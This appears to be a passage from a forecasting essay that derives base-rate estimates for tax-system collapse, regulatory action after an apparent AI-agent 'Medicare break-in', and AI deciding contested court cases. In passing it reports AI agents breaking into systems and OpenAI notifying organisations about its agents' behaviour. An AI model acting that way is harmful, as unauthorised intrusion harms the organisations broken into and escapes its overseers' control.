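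The first question is written in money, not as a share of GDP, because Ireland's tax share fell mainly when its GDP jumped. The scorecard gives a starting estimate as follows. Thirteen of the forecasts in the table said that technology would end a working legal regime or take over its job, and they concerned six regimes. Copyright has survived for 43 years since the first of those forecasts, income tax for 32, national law online for 30, privacy law for 28, gun control for 13 and contract law for 11. That makes 157 years with no collapse. A yearly chance of zero would be overconfident, so a cautious forecaster can pretend that one collapse is just about to happen. The yearly chance is then 1/157, or about 0.6%, and over the nine years to 2035 it adds up to

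1 − (1 − 1/157)^9 ≈ 6%.

This figure is rough. A true rate as high as 1.9% a year would still have produced no collapse about one time in twenty, and it would imply a 16% chance of one by 2035. A long depression could also make the answer "yes" even if law had not failed.

The estimate should then change with the evidence. For example, by 2030 wages might supply a much smaller share of tax, with nothing replacing them. A forecaster who thinks this is three times as likely if a "yes" is coming as if it is not should triple the odds of "yes" from 6:94 to 18:94, a chance of about 16%. New taxes on AI companies would bring the estimate back down if they raised money.

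The useful evidence for the second question is how long authorities took to act against a firm after a new kind of conduct appeared. They took months to act on Yahoo's auctions and ChatGPT in Italy, about two years on Napster and Facebook's 2009 privacy settings, about ten years on Facebook's face scans, and 26 years on sales tax for distant sellers. In four of these six cases, they took less than the four and a half years between the Medicare break-in and the end of 2030. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard correction for small samples, gives an estimate of 5 out of 8, or about 63%.

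That estimate is probably too high, because it is easy to overlook cases in which nobody acted. A company might also settle with its victims privately, and a fine for late reporting, which is much easier to prove, would not count. But Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour, so there are many possible plaintiffs. A new Australian offence would also raise the estimate, but only for break-ins after it takes effect.

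The third question has the fewest past forecasts to draw on. Three of the thirteen, by Stefik, Lessig, and Wright and De Filippi, expected software to take over the job of legal rules, and none was right about the law. The same correction gives an estimate of 1 in 5, or 20%. The EU's AI Act, which covers 22 of the 38 OECD countries, is a reason to go lower. It treats AI that helps judges decide as high-risk, and its preamble says the final decision must stay with a human. Long court backlogs and good results from AI arbitration would be reasons to go higher, especially if the losing side could appeal to a human judge.

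The question says "contested" to exclude cases like the payment orders that German courts have issued by computer since the 1980s for debts that nobody disputes. Announcements should not count either. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for claims of less than €7,000, but in 2022 the Estonian justice ministry said that it was not.
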